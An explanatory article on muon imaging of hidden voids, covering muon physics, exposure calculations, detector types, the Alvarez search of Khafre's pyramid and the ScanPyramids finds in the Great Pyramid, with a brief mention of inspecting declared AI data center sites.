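# Cosmic-ray muon imaging of hidden voids, from the Great Pyramid to the inspection of declared sites

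## How cosmic-ray muons reveal missing rock

Muography images the inside of large objects by counting muons, which are particles like heavy electrons. Cosmic rays produce muons when they strike the upper atmosphere, and the most energetic ones can cross hundreds of metres of rock. Rock stops the rest, so fewer muons emerge along lines that pass through more rock. A detector that records each muon's direction can map how much matter lies between it and the sky. If a line passes through a chamber or tunnel, more muons arrive than solid rock would let through, and this excess indicates a void.

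Researchers have used the method on two Egyptian pyramids, on volcanoes, in mines and railway tunnels, and on the damaged reactors at Fukushima. It might also help inspectors if states agreed to limit AI data centers and each reported the location and layout of its facilities. Inspectors would want to know that no undeclared hall (an excavated room missing from the report) lies at or under a declared site. Whether muon imaging could detect one depends, as in the earlier cases, on the depth of the rock, the size of the void, the size of the detector, where it can be placed and how long it can count muons.

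The first practical use came in the 1950s, when E. P. George moved a Geiger counter on rails along a tunnel in Australia and worked out from the count rate how much material lay overhead. *Atmospheric muons as an imaging tool* (Bonechi, D'Alessandro and Giammanco, 2019) describes that material as ice, but the title of George's 1955 article, *Cosmic rays measure overburden of tunnel*, does not mention ice. (Overburden is the rock and soil above a detector or a cavity.) The counter could not record the muons' directions, so George got one number for each position along the rails rather than an image. Imaging began in the 1960s, when Luis Alvarez's team used an instrument that could follow muon tracks inside an Egyptian pyramid.

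### Where the muons come from

The cosmic rays that reach Earth are mostly protons (Alvarez-Muñiz, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Cosmic Rays*). They hit the nuclei of air atoms, typically about 15 km up, and create short-lived pions and kaons, which decay into muons. A muon at rest lives for 2.2 microseconds on average. Light covers only about 660 m in that time, so few muons would reach the ground if relativity did not slow their decay. Bonechi and colleagues estimate that a muon with an energy of 4 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy) travels about 24 km on average before it decays, which is far enough to reach the ground.

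Muons penetrate matter so well for two reasons. They are not subject to the strong nuclear force, so they pass through nuclei that would break up a proton. They are also about 200 times as heavy as electrons, so they lose roughly 40,000 times less energy by radiation than electrons do.

About one muon crosses each horizontal square centimetre at sea level every minute, or 10,000 per square metre. This rule of thumb comes from *Cosmic Rays* (Beatty, Matthews and Wakely, 2021), in an earlier edition of the Particle Data Group's review, the standard reference in particle physics. The round number is on the high side; *Muon Imaging* (2022), a survey by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts the rate at roughly 100 per square metre per second, or 6,000 a minute. At either rate, one or two muons pass through an open hand every second.

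Most muons come from high in the sky. Their intensity falls roughly as the square of the cosine of the zenith angle, the angle between a muon's direction and the vertical. At 60° the intensity is a quarter of its overhead value, and at 80° it is 3 percent. Bonechi and colleagues mention one detector that took about eight times as long to gather the same number of muons when it lay on its side as when it pointed up.

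The cosine-squared law describes muons of about 3 GeV. Far above 100 GeV, the intensity rises with zenith angle, up to about 70°, because pions that travel at a slant spend longer in thin air and more of them decay before they hit anything. A flat layer of rock has the opposite effect, since a slanting path through it is longer. Bogdanova, Gavrilov and colleagues, in *Cosmic muon flux at shallow depths underground*, calculated that the two effects nearly cancel under 10 to 100 m of flat rock, where the cosine-squared law still holds.

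### From energy loss to a muon count

Every muographic survey relies on a four-step calculation that starts from opacity, which is density added up along the muon's path. Physicists measure opacity in grams per square centimetre or in metres of water equivalent, where one metre of water equals 100 g/cm². "Standard rock" has a density of 2.65 g/cm³, so 100 m of it has an opacity of 26,500 g/cm², or 265 metres of water equivalent.

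The first step is the energy that a muon loses in crossing an opacity X:

−dE/dX = a + bE

The term a is the loss from ionisation, the knocking of electrons off atoms, and hardly varies with energy. The term bE covers losses from radiation, from creating electron-positron pairs and from collisions with nuclei, all of which grow in proportion to energy. For a 100 GeV muon in standard rock, Beatty and colleagues give a as 2.44 MeV per g/cm² (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV) and b as 3.04 millionths per g/cm². At that energy bE is only 0.30 MeV per g/cm², and the muon loses about 0.73 GeV in every metre of rock. bE overtakes a somewhere between 500 and 700 GeV.

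The second step turns the loss into a threshold. If a and b are constants, the equation integrates to give the least energy with which a muon can enter the rock and still get through:

E_min = (a/b)(e^(bX) − 1)

For the first hundred metres or so this is close to aX, so the energy a muon needs to cross the rock is nearly proportional to the opacity. Tables such as the Particle Data Group's *Muons in standard rock* give more exact values for how far a muon of each energy travels. At sea level the mean muon energy is about 4 GeV, and a 4 GeV muon stops after 8 m of rock. Muography of deeper rock therefore relies on a small minority of unusually energetic muons.

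The third step counts that minority, by adding up the spectrum of muons at the surface from the threshold upwards:

I(X, θ) = ∫ Φ(E, θ) dE, from E_min(X) to infinity

Here Φ is the number of muons per unit of energy arriving at zenith angle θ, and I is the intensity that survives. For Φ physicists often use a formula due to Thomas Gaisser:

Φ = 0.14 E^(−2.7) × [ 1/(1 + 1.1 E cos θ/115) + 0.054/(1 + 1.1 E cos θ/850) ]

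The energy is in GeV and the result in muons per square centimetre per second per steradian per GeV. (The steradian is the unit of solid angle, and the sky above the horizon covers about 6.3 steradians.) The first fraction describes muons from pions and the second those from kaons. The flux falls as a steep power of E, so doubling the threshold removes well over half of the remaining muons.

The last step brings in the instrument:

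N = t × A × I

N is the number of muons, t is the exposure time, and A is the acceptance, which is the detector's area times the solid angle over which it counts muons. In *Geophysical muon imaging*, Lesparre, Gibert and colleagues (2010) set out the whole calculation in this form to plan surveys of volcanoes and underground laboratories.

The table below applies the chain to muons coming straight down through standard rock. The threshold energies are interpolated from the Particle Data Group's range values, and the intensities come from integrating Gaisser's formula above those thresholds. The last column gives the rise in intensity when the opacity falls by 1 percent, which determines how clearly a void shows.

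| Depth of rock | Opacity (m water equivalent) | Minimum energy (GeV) | Muons per cm² per steradian per day | Share of the surface intensity | Rise for 1% less opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 133 | 29 | 16 | 1 in 40 | 2.2% |
| 100 m | 265 | 62 | 3.4 | 1 in 180 | 2.3% |
| 200 m | 530 | 134 | 0.61 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 400 m | 1,060 | 307 | 0.086 | 1 in 7,000 | 3.1% |

The two upper rows are less certain than the two lower ones because Gaisser's formula is accurate only above about 100 GeV and overestimates the number of muons below that. Bogdanova and colleagues fitted a different spectrum for shallow depths, and the same integral over it gives about 13, 2.9, 0.57 and 0.08 for the four rows. The figure for 50 m may therefore be too high by a quarter, and the one for 400 m by a few percent.

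Measurements agree with this. Ludwig, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *The muon intensity in the Felsenkeller shallow underground laboratory*, counted muons under 45 m of rock in old brewery tunnels in Dresden. At the end of one tunnel, the vertical intensity was equal to 15 muons per square centimetre per steradian per day. They give the overburden as 140 metres of water equivalent, but 45 m of rock at the density they measured comes to 121, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. Scaled to 50 m of standard rock, their result is between about 12 and 17 in the same units.

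*Muon-Induced Background Study for Underground Laboratories* fits data from deep laboratories, and its fit gives 0.08 for the 400 m row. Reichenbacher and de Jong (2007) carried out the same chain of calculations from Gaisser's formula in *Calculation of the Underground Muon Intensity Crouch Curve*. Their result matched the world average of underground measurements at 1,000 metres of water equivalent, which is very near the depth in the 400 m row.

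In *Measurements of muon flux in the Pyhäsalmi underground laboratory*, Enqvist, Mattila and colleagues towed a trailer with 1.5 m² of detector to several levels of a mine in Finland. They collected 13,232 muons in eight days at 400 m, and 1,206 in nearly four months at 1,390 m. The full series of measurements, reprinted in *Cosmic Ray Induced Neutron Production in a Lead Target* (2024), shows that the flux drops by a factor of 5.7 between 210 and 420 metres of water equivalent. The calculation above gives 5.2, a difference well within the measurement errors.

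Lesparre and colleagues' paper contains two errors that could mislead anyone planning a survey from it, though neither affects their method. For the Mont Terri laboratory in Switzerland, they state an intensity of 0.25 under an average of 400 m of rock, but a few lines later they use 0.22 to 0.26 for 300 m. The calculation supports 300 m. They also write that a telescope with an acceptance of 15 cm² sr would record as many as 1,000 muons a day through 100 m of rock. At 3.4 muons per cm² sr per day, it would record about 50. Their figure of one muon a day through 1,000 m is too high by a similar factor.

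### How long the detector must count

Muons arrive at random, so a count of N muons varies by about √N. A void is detectable only if it adds clearly more muons than that.

Suppose that solid rock would let through an intensity I in some direction, and that a void raises it by ΔI. Over an exposure time t the void adds t × A × ΔI muons to an expected count of t × A × I. The significance of the excess, in units of sigma, is the first number divided by the square root of the second. Asking for at least n sigma and squaring both sides gives

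t × A × (ΔI)² / I > n²

With n = 1 this is the feasibility condition of Lesparre and colleagues.

A gap 5 m high in 100 m of rock, seen from directly below, reduces the opacity by 5 percent and raises the muon intensity by about 13 percent, from 3.4 to 3.8 muons per square centimetre per steradian per day. Detecting the increase requires the product of time and acceptance to exceed about 18 cm² sr days for one sigma and 460 for five. A detector with an acceptance of 15 cm² sr would need a little over a day for one sigma and about a month for five.

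Muography is slow because of the squares in the condition. A void half as high needs four times the exposure, and going from one sigma to five multiplies any exposure by 25. Lesparre and colleagues estimated that a detector at Mont Terri with an acceptance of about 100 cm² sr would need 90 to 96 days to detect, at one sigma, a 10 m shift in the boundary between clay and limestone within 300 m of rock. At five sigma, the same measurement would take more than six years.

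One sigma is far too weak a standard for a search, because the telescope in their paper sorts muons into 961 directions at once. Even if the rock were perfectly uniform, about 150 directions would exceed the expected count by more than one sigma by chance, and about one would exceed it by more than three. At five sigma, a false alarm in any of the 961 directions is very unlikely. The condition also assumes that the expected intensity is known exactly. If it is estimated from a second count of the same length, for instance in a neighbouring direction, that count adds its own chance variation and the required exposure doubles.

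The acceptance of 15 cm² sr is for one of those directions, and the operator can partly adjust it. The telescope has two square grids of 256 pixels, set 80 cm apart, and each pixel is 5 cm across. Moving the grids further apart sharpens the directions but leaves fewer muons in each. Merging neighbouring directions puts more muons in each but makes the image coarser. The team at Mont Terri merged theirs in groups of seven to reach 100 cm² sr.

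Counting muons for longer does not reduce systematic errors, which are errors not due to chance. The worst of these in muography comes from uncertainty about the rock's density. Muon absorption depends only on opacity, which is density times length, so rock that is 5 percent less dense than assumed lets through the same number of extra muons as a void filling 5 percent of the path. In Dresden, Ludwig and colleagues measured the density of rock samples as 2.69 ± 0.06 g/cm³. This 2 percent uncertainty in density produces a 5 percent uncertainty in muon intensity, enough to mask an empty layer 1 m high.

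An error in the assumed rock density can usually be distinguished from a chamber because it changes the muon count by about the same proportion in every direction, while a chamber raises the count in a few directions but not in neighbouring ones. An excess with sharp edges is therefore much better evidence of a chamber than a general surplus. This reasoning fails if a void fills the detector's whole view or if the rock contains pockets of lighter material.

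The shape of the ground matters as much as its density. At seven of the eight positions in Dresden, the muon flux was highest at 55 to 65° off the vertical, towards a cliff, where the path through rock was short. Without a terrain map, this high flux would look like an enormous cavity. With good maps and rock data, the expected count is now quite reliable. A calculation in Piro (2024) that used terrain profiles and local rock chemistry agreed with the measured muon flux at most underground laboratories.

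The muon flux is also not quite steady. Lesparre and colleagues cite seasonal swings in the high-energy muon rate of 5 percent in a deep Italian laboratory and 10 percent in Antarctica, both following the temperature of the stratosphere. They advise first measuring the open-sky flux at the site with the same detector, instead of relying on a published spectrum.

### Why the void must lie between the detector and the sky

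Nearly all muons travel downwards, and a muon can carry information about a void only if it crosses the void before the detector. A line drawn upwards from the detector must therefore pass through the void and reach open sky. For a chamber in a hill, the detector can sit in a tunnel below the chamber, or beside it at a similar level or lower, pointed upwards at an angle.

A detector on the surface directly above a buried hall records only muons that have not yet reached the hall. Its count is the same whether the hall exists or not, and no increase in size or exposure time changes this. (A few muons do travel upwards, because neutrinos that have crossed the Earth produce them in the rock, but they are many millions of times rarer.)

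A detector beside the target records fewer muons, because its line of sight runs at a large zenith angle, where muons are scarcer, and usually crosses more rock than a vertical line would. The line of sight must also pass through the void. A detector on flat ground cannot image a hall 50 m down, whether it sits beside the hall or directly above it, because every line from the detector to the sky stays above ground. Volcanoes and pyramids can be imaged from the side because they rise above the detector, but imaging a void under a plain requires placing the detector underground.

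Giammanco (2025), in *Imaging with muons*, a seminar on the state of the field, says the method's main limitations include the low natural rate of muons and that it is often impractical to put detectors underneath the object being imaged. Giammanco adds that faster conventional methods exist for most uses, so muography makes sense only where it does something they cannot, such as reaching deeper.

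Scattering imaging, a different method, restricts detector placement even more. Muography needs only one detector, behind the target, to count the muons that get through, whereas scattering imaging needs one on each side to track every muon in and out and measure its deflection. Electric fields near atomic nuclei deflect the muons, and heavy elements deflect them much more than light ones. Bonechi and colleagues quote typical deflections for a 3 GeV muon crossing 10 cm of material: 2.3 milliradians in water, 11 in iron and 20 in lead. A milliradian is about a seventeenth of a degree. This sensitivity to heavy elements makes the technique good at finding uranium in a lorry or checking a cask of nuclear waste. It dates only from 2003, half a century after George's work in the tunnel.

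Scattering imaging suits small and medium objects because the target has to fit between two detectors and enough muons have to pass through it and both detectors. Imaging a void under tens of metres of rock this way would require a detector below as well as above, and the lower detector alone would be enough for muography. Muon tomography means a three-dimensional image built from muon measurements at several positions, but many engineers use the phrase for scattering imaging, as Niederleithinger, Hektor and Mahon (2025) do in *Muography for structural inspection and assessment*.

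### Film, plastic and gas

Nearly all muographic work uses three kinds of detector. All three detect a muon from the atoms it ionises along its path.

Emulsion films are photographic plates with very fine grains. A muon leaves a track in the plate that is visible under a microscope after development. Scintillators are plastics that give off a flash of light when a muon crosses them. A telescope usually has several planes of crossed plastic bars, and the bars that flash in each plane fix a point on the muon's track. Gas detectors collect the electrons that the muon frees in a thin volume of gas under high voltage. There are many types of gas detector. *Investigation of Thick-GEM detectors fabricated in India for muography application* (2026) lists drift tubes, resistive plate chambers and several finely patterned types, including the Micromegas, which uses a metal mesh to amplify the signal.

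| | Emulsion film | Scintillator bars | Gas detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Flat plates, with tracking layers about 1 mm thick | Planes 30 to 80 cm wide, up to about 1 m apart | From a box under 40 cm long to large panels |
| Power | None | Modest; solar panels can supply it | Modest, but with high voltage and often a gas supply |
| Angular precision | About 3 milliradians | 50 to 100 milliradians with 5 cm pixels | About 15 milliradians in a portable model |
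| Readable during the exposure | No | Yes | Yes |

Emulsion does best on size and precision, and because it needs no electricity, it can be left for months in places where no other detector would work. However, it gives no results until the end of the exposure. The plates record every particle from the moment they are made, with the tracks overlapping and no record of when each one arrived. Heat damages the plates. Reading them requires automated microscopes, which, according to the IAEA survey, take hours per square centimetre and are available in only a few laboratories.

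Scintillators are the most common choice, according to *A mobile high spatial-resolution Muography instrument based on large-area Micromegas detectors* (2025). They are cheap and sturdy, and Lesparre and colleagues ran theirs on solar panels near the summit of Etna. But finer images require more and narrower bars, which makes the detector more expensive. *MuGrid-v2* (2025) describes a detector that avoids the cost of cutting strips by using a 3D-printed grid to divide the light from one uncut sheet of plastic into 27 channels. *Three-dimensional density and air-rock interface reconstruction with muography* (2026) reports a later survey of a hill from a Chinese research tunnel beneath it, in which the instrument could locate a muon to within 4.6 mm on planes 30 cm wide.

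Gas detectors fall in between. The one that Ludwig and colleagues moved around the Dresden tunnels fitted, with its electronics, in a case of 28.5 by 38 by 32.5 cm and resolved directions to 0.85°. At every position, it spent three to four days in each of seven orientations, and it sent out its data over a wireless network every few days. It needed a small, constant flow of argon and carbon dioxide. The usual drawbacks of gas detectors are leaks, the need for gas bottles and drifting signal strength, though Giammanco's group has built a sealed version that needs filling only once.

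Muons scatter slightly as they pass through rock, which limits how much detector precision is useful. Lesparre and colleagues put the resulting blur at about 20 milliradians behind 50 m of rock and 12 behind 300 m, where the surviving muons are more energetic. At a distance of 50 m, 20 milliradians corresponds to 1 m. Emulsion is several times sharper than that, and the portable gas detector roughly matches it. A detector with 5 cm pixels on planes 80 cm apart is coarser. Its blur of about 3 m at the same distance would hide a narrow shaft but not a hall.

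## The search of Khafre's pyramid and its negative result

Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, and his team chose to search Khafre's pyramid, the second largest at Giza. (Older works call Khafre Chephren, and his father Khufu Cheops.) It is nearly as tall as Khufu's Great Pyramid but much simpler inside. The Great Pyramid has two rooms in its stonework, the King's Chamber and the Queen's Chamber, and a tall sloping passage, the Grand Gallery. Khafre's pyramid has no known room in its stonework, and its burial chamber, the Belzoni Chamber, lies just below the base, near the centre. Alvarez thought Khafre's architects might have hidden their upper rooms better than Khufu's had, and in 1965 he proposed looking for them with muons.

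The Belzoni Chamber suited the search because most of the pyramid stands above it. Egyptian and American physicists installed their equipment there in the spring of 1967, but war broke out that June and recording began only in early 1968. *Search for Hidden Chambers in the Pyramids* (Alvarez, Anderson and colleagues, 1970) describes two spark chambers, each 1.8 m square, one 30 cm above the other. A spark chamber is a gas detector in which a passing particle sets off a spark. The positions of the sparks in the two chambers give the muon's direction. Each chamber came in two halves because a full square would not fit through the pyramid's passages. Three layers of scintillator triggered the recording. The team put 1.2 m of iron above the lowest layer to stop the slowest muons, which scatter most in rock.

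The run lasted several months and recorded more than a million muons, which had crossed about 100 m of limestone on average. Lynch (1973), in *Locating Chambers in an Egyptian Pyramid Using Cosmic Ray Muons*, gives the rate as about one a second. At that rate, a million muons would take less than twelve days to record, so the equipment was probably idle for much of the run. The team kept 650,000 muons for analysis. It discarded about a third of the total, mostly because contaminated neon had left parts of the spark chambers insensitive, but also because some muons had passed close to the edge of a counter.

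### Testing the detector on the pyramid's own shape

The team first considered testing the equipment in the Queen's Chamber of the Great Pyramid, to see whether it would detect the King's Chamber above. They decided this was too easy, because the King's Chamber is so close that it would give a large signal, as cruder cosmic-ray experiments had already shown. A convincing test needed a small feature behind as much rock as possible, such as the four ridges where the faces of Khafre's pyramid meet.

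A muon that enters the pyramid 10 m to one side of a ridge crosses 2.3 m less limestone than one that enters at the ridge. The team expected the thinner rock to raise the muon intensity by 5 percent. A room 5 m high, the average for the known chambers in the two pyramids, would raise it by about 10 percent. They assumed that intensity falls as the square of the rock's thickness; the calculation for standard rock in the previous section gives 13 percent for the room. A detector that could pick out the ridges should therefore find such a room easily.

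In September 1968 the first plots showed the muon count dipping at the pyramid's ridges, as expected. The directions of the dips located the detector to within 1 m of its surveyed position from north to south and 2 m from east to west.

The second, harder test was to detect the cap of smooth outer casing that medieval builders left near the top when they stripped the rest of the pyramid. When the team compared their counts with a simulated pyramid that had no cap, fewer muons arrived from the top of the real pyramid than the simulation predicted. The shortfall disappeared when they added the cap to the simulation. Although the muons had passed through more than 100 m of limestone, their counts gave roughly the same cap thickness as an aerial survey.

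### The search for a chamber

To look for rooms, the team divided the sky above the detector into 900 squares of 3° by 3°, about 750 of which received enough muons to be useful. A typical square had 1,600 muons, so its chance variation was 2.5 percent. A 10 percent excess in a single square would be four sigma, and a room the size of the King's Chamber would cover several adjacent squares.

Predicting the count from a solid pyramid was harder than dealing with chance, because the prediction had to be accurate to within a few percent in every direction. Over about 40 attempts, the team refined the simulation until it included the pyramid's measured surface, the walls of the Belzoni Chamber and the position of every counter. They judged each attempt by chi-squared, which measures each difference between prediction and count in sigma, squares it and adds up the results. A perfect simulation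 would score about 750. The first attempts scored nearly 3,000, and the score had fallen to about 1,400 by the time the team received the survey of the pyramid's surface.

The poor simulations produced convincing false chambers. Alvarez and colleagues mention three signals that vanished as the geometry improved. One looked like a King's Chamber about 30 m above the detector and almost exactly on the pyramid's axis. Forrest, who corresponded with Alvarez, describes a false alarm in April 1968, when the data seemed to show a cavity so large that the pyramid should have collapsed into it. Within about three days, the team traced the problem to an error in how the computer sorted the muons. A newspaper later turned the episode into a story about "scientifically impossible" results, and the story spread through books on the occult.

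To reach the final chi-squared of 905, the team had to assume that the detector's sensitivity varied smoothly by several percent from north to south. This is the weakest step in the analysis, because they had no independent measurement of the variation. They did have some evidence that the equipment caused it, because the two halves of the spark chambers needed different corrections, whereas a real cavity would have affected both. They also simulated a cavity just above the detector and could not reproduce the variation. Even so, a correction this broad could hide part of the signal from a wide cavity close overhead.

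A score of 905 is still higher than chance would explain. The excess corresponds to remaining errors of about 1 percent in a typical square, small compared with the 10 percent the team was looking for. No square in the final comparison differed from the prediction for a solid pyramid by as much as four sigma.

The team then checked how a real chamber would have appeared in the same data. They placed a room the size of the King's Chamber in the simulated pyramid, 40 m above the detector, and filled it with material twice as dense as limestone. The simulation then predicted fewer muons from that direction, so the real counts showed an excess there, as they would if the real pyramid had an empty room and the simulated one were solid. The excess stood out as a cluster of neighbouring squares, a few of which Lynch puts at five or six sigma.

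### What the result excludes

The team concluded that no unknown chamber about the size of the King's Chamber lay above the Belzoni Chamber within a cone extending 35° from the vertical. They were confident that they would have seen one anywhere in that cone.

The cone covers 19 percent of the pyramid's volume. It widens upwards from a point at the detector, so it contains most of the pyramid's upper half but little of the lower half. At a height of 40 m, the cone is 56 m across, where the pyramid is about 155 m wide. A room at that height could have been well inside the pyramid but outside the cone.

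Smaller rooms within the cone could also have escaped notice. By the team's rule, a room 2 m high would add about 4 percent to the count, or 1.6 sigma in a typical square, and dozens of the 750 squares would differ by that much by chance. Counting more muons would not remove the remaining errors of 1 percent, which are equivalent to about half a metre of rock. An article in Caltech's magazine in May 1973 was therefore too optimistic in saying that longer counting would eventually reveal any chamber, however small.

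The search could not reveal anything below the detector, since muons arrive from above. Barakat, El Dessouki and colleagues, in *Electromagnetic Sounder Experiments at the Pyramids of Giza*, call this the method's principal limitation and add that the search could also miss a chamber very close to the Belzoni Chamber. In 1974 they tried radio pulses instead, which in principle can find rooms in any direction. The limestone absorbed the pulses so strongly that a 1.2-megawatt transmitter on the pyramid's face produced no detectable signal in the Belzoni Chamber, about 80 m away through the stone.

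Another objection is that the detector could have missed even a large enough room within its view if the room had a dense roof. Maglich (2004), in *Probing Pyramids to Identify Internal Structure*, pointed out that the King's Chamber in the Great Pyramid has a heavy granite roof, and that granite is denser than limestone. A muon crossing both the roof and the room might pass through as much matter as it would in solid limestone, which would hide the room from a detector below. Maglich calculated that the granite's extra mass offsets the room's empty space to within 5 percent, and argued that Alvarez's detector could not have found the King's Chamber from underneath.

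A granite roof could cancel a room's signal along some lines of sight but is unlikely to hide the whole room. At the densities Maglich gives, 1.8 for limestone and 2.7 for granite, the granite would have to be twice as thick as the room is high. The proportions of roof and room along a path change with its angle, so a roof that cancelled the room in one direction would leave an excess or a shortage of muons in others. Alvarez replied to Maglich that a granite roof would have shown up as a patch of high density, which he had not seen. Menchaca-Roca (2004), who led a later search in Mexico, agreed that cancellation in every direction was unlikely. The cruder cosmic-ray experiments that Alvarez's team mentioned are also evidence against Maglich's argument, because they had shown that the King's Chamber would give a large signal.

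### When "nothing found" means "nothing there"

In *The pyramid detectives*, Melesio recounts that in the 1970s Alvarez furiously corrected Menchaca for saying he had found nothing, insisting that he had shown there was nothing inside the pyramid. Trower (2013), in *Chephren pyramid*, makes the same correction to a magazine article. The distinction matters, although "nothing inside the pyramid" is a far stronger claim than the one in the 1970 paper.

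A negative result means that a search found no void above a stated size in a stated volume. An archaeologist or inspector needs three things to use it. The first is the volume searched, because readers may otherwise assume that the search covered the whole structure. The second is a minimum size, because every search misses voids that are small enough. The third is evidence that the instrument could detect a known feature at least as hard to detect as the void, because a faulty detector may also find nothing. The 1970 paper provides all three: the volume is a 35° cone, the minimum size is that of the King's Chamber, and the known features are the pyramid's ridges and cap. Its simulated chamber connects the minimum size to the evidence of detection by showing how a room of that size would have looked in the actual data.

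The team's later work on the other 81 percent is less complete. In 1972 they received money to continue, left out the iron and put the detector on a mount that could tilt and turn. They pointed it at the west face and then at the other sides. With the detector tilted 55° towards the northeast, they recorded 380,000 muons and saw the shadow of the Great Pyramid on the horizon through about 150 m of limestone, which clearly showed that the instrument worked. Lynch wrote in September 1973 that there was as yet no evidence of a chamber. Barakat and colleagues state that the low-angle measurements showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that no chamber existed in the rest of the pyramid above the bedrock, but their only reference is a *Los Angeles Times* article of April 1974. The claim may well be right for large rooms, but it is hard to say how large, because they give no minimum size and there is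 no analysis like that of 1970.

Menchaca's team had more trouble at the Pyramid of the Sun at Teotihuacan, near Mexico City. The pyramid is about 75 m high and made of soil rather than limestone blocks. A narrow ancient tunnel runs under it to a small cave near the centre, where the team assembled a detector with an area of 1 m². Aguilar, Alfaro and colleagues (2013) reported on three years of data in *Search for cavities in the Teotihuacan Pyramid of the Sun*. The detector counted about 2.7 muons a second, close to the simulated rate, but fewer than a tenth of them left a complete track. The team also lost data to power cuts and variations in the gas mixture.

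The counts revealed known features of the pyramid's outer shape. They also showed that the south side was about 20 percent less dense than the north. A difference this large complicates a search for rooms, because a room 5 m high removes only about 7 percent of the material along a 75 m path. The room would still have sharper edges than a gradual change in the soil, but the simulation would have to include the uneven density before anyone could look for it. Newspapers reported that the pyramid might collapse like a sandcastle, on the theory that the lighter soil was drying out.

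When the detector came out in May 2015, after a project of some 15 years, Menchaca still would not say whether there was a chamber. Dacey visited during the dismantling and reported in *Particle-physics lab beneath a Mexican pyramid* the impression that the team had too little data for a firm conclusion. By then the team had shown that it could detect known features, but it had neither found a chamber nor ruled out one of any stated size.

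### Later work on Khafre's pyramid

In 2017 a Polish school team that had won a competition at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, compared one of Alvarez's early plots with its own simple model of the pyramid (Gutowski, Jóźwiak and colleagues, 2017, *The secret chambers in the Chephren Pyramid*). The team suggested that a slight excess of muons to one side might be due to a room like the King's Chamber, and wondered whether a shortage elsewhere might be due to the pharaoh's gold. The model assumes a perfect pyramid with smooth faces and is much cruder than the simulations that gave Alvarez's team three false signals, so the comparison is very weak evidence for a chamber.

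New measurements would be more useful. The ScIDEP collaboration, which began in 2020, is building two scintillator telescopes for the pyramid. Gamal, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The ScIDEP Muon Radiography Project at the Egyptian Pyramid of Khafre*, plan to put one in the Belzoni Chamber and the other outside, and combine the two views into a three-dimensional image. They expect about 1.44 muons per square metre per second in the chamber. At that rate, one of their detectors, with plates 61 cm square, would need at least two weeks to match the 650,000 muons of the 1970 analysis.

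The project had no data from the pyramid by June 2026. Geeraerts, Tytgat and colleagues (2026), in a conference poster with the same title, presented simulations in which eight detectors around the pyramid located a void of 30 by 30 by 60 m. That void has more than a hundred times the volume of the King's Chamber, so the simulations do not yet show that the new telescopes could detect a smaller void than Alvarez could. The collaboration still had to finish the detectors and arrange access with the Egyptian authorities.

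## The hidden void and corridor in the Great Pyramid

Muon detectors have found two previously unknown spaces in the Great Pyramid. One is a void at least 30 m long, deep in the stonework, which three research groups reported in 2017. The other is a 9 m corridor just behind the north face, which a camera has since filmed. Both finds came from ScanPyramids, a project that Egypt's antiquities ministry launched in October 2015. According to the Technical University of Munich's *ScanPyramids Project*, Cairo University's engineering faculty leads it with the HIP Institute, a French non-profit that studies cultural heritage.

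Earlier searches of the Great Pyramid had been inconclusive. In 1986 a French team measured small variations in gravity, drilled three holes from the passage that leads to the Queen's Chamber to look for a hidden room, and found sand. *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid* (Morishima, Kuno and colleagues, 2017) cites a later analysis of the gravity data that dismissed the idea of a room there. It also mentions a 1988 radar survey that suggested an unknown corridor parallel to the same passage.

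The pyramid is now 139 m high and 230 m wide. Its main passages run north to south, about 7 m east of the centre. The Grand Gallery is 8.6 m high and 47 m long but only 1 to 2 m wide, and it slopes upwards to the south until it reaches the level of the King's Chamber. The Queen's Chamber is lower down, near the centre, so both lie above a detector placed there. The physicists could therefore test their instruments on two large known spaces, whereas Alvarez had only the outer shape of Khafre's pyramid to test his on.

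### Three kinds of detector

Nagoya University's group went first, with emulsion films in the Queen's Chamber and in a niche beside it. Procureur, Morishima and colleagues (2023), in *Precise characterization of a corridor-shaped structure in Khufu's Pyramid*, explain how the group excludes tracks recorded before the exposure. It stacks two or more films at the start of the exposure and keeps only the tracks that line up across them. Older tracks do not line up because the films were arranged differently when those particles passed. The group changes the films every few months because tracks fade and natural radioactivity in the stones adds false ones. It develops the films in a darkroom at the Grand Egyptian Museum's conservation centre and scans them in Nagoya.

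The films recorded 4.4 million tracks in 98 days at one position and 6.2 million in 140 days at the other, or about 45,000 a day at each. The total is 16 times the number of muons Alvarez's team analysed. The exposures were long because only about 1 percent of muons reach the inner chambers, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Great Pyramid of Giza is hiding a huge, unexplored space* (2017).

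The films showed muon excesses from the Grand Gallery and the King's Chamber. They also showed a third excess, of more than 10 sigma, above the gallery and roughly parallel to it, where nobody knew of any space. This excess was about as strong as the gallery's, so the team inferred that the void had a similar cross-section.

The films also provide evidence against Maglich's objection to the search of Khafre's pyramid. He argued that a granite roof could hide a room like the King's Chamber from a detector underneath, but the films detected the King's Chamber, which has such a roof, from below and somewhat to one side.

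KEK, Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, checked the result in the same chamber with a telescope of scintillator bars 1.2 m across. For the first five months, the new void overlapped the Grand Gallery in the telescope's view. The physicists then moved the telescope 2.9 m, which separated the two. The excesses in KEK's data were about 5 to 11 percent, and the void's statistical significance again exceeded 10 sigma.

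In stone about 100 m thick, an excess of 5 to 11 percent corresponds to 2 to 4 m of missing stone, well short of the 8.6 m height of the gallery that the void is supposed to resemble. The difference is probably due to the void's width. A void 1 or 2 m wide and tens of metres away fills only part of the area that a 1.2 m detector covers in any one direction, so the solid stone on either side reduces the measured excess.

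CEA, the French atomic energy commission, placed gas detectors outside the pyramid, in front of the north face, for two months. Detection was difficult there because muons from the middle of the pyramid arrive at a large zenith angle, where they are scarce, and the centre is 115 m in from the edge of the face. But a telescope to the north points roughly along the Grand Gallery, and a long void viewed from its end removes far more stone from a muon's path than the same void viewed from below. CEA's telescopes detected the Grand Gallery and, in the core of the pyramid, a second muon excess of more than five sigma in the direction of the new void.

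The agreement between the three types of detector is strong evidence because they fail in different ways. Bad development can spoil a film, a dead scintillator bar can leave a stripe in an image, and a gas detector can lose sensitivity as its gas changes. It is hard to think of a fault that would produce the same false void in all three.

### How two viewpoints gave a position

A single muon image shows the direction of a void but not its distance. A small void close to the detector and a wider one further away can cover the same patch of the image. A second image from another position can tell them apart, because a nearby void shifts more between the two images than a distant one.

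Suppose that two detectors stand at the same level, a distance b apart, and that a void lies at a height h above them. If the void appears at angles θ₁ and θ₂ from the vertical, measured along the line between the detectors, then

h = b / (tan θ₁ − tan θ₂)

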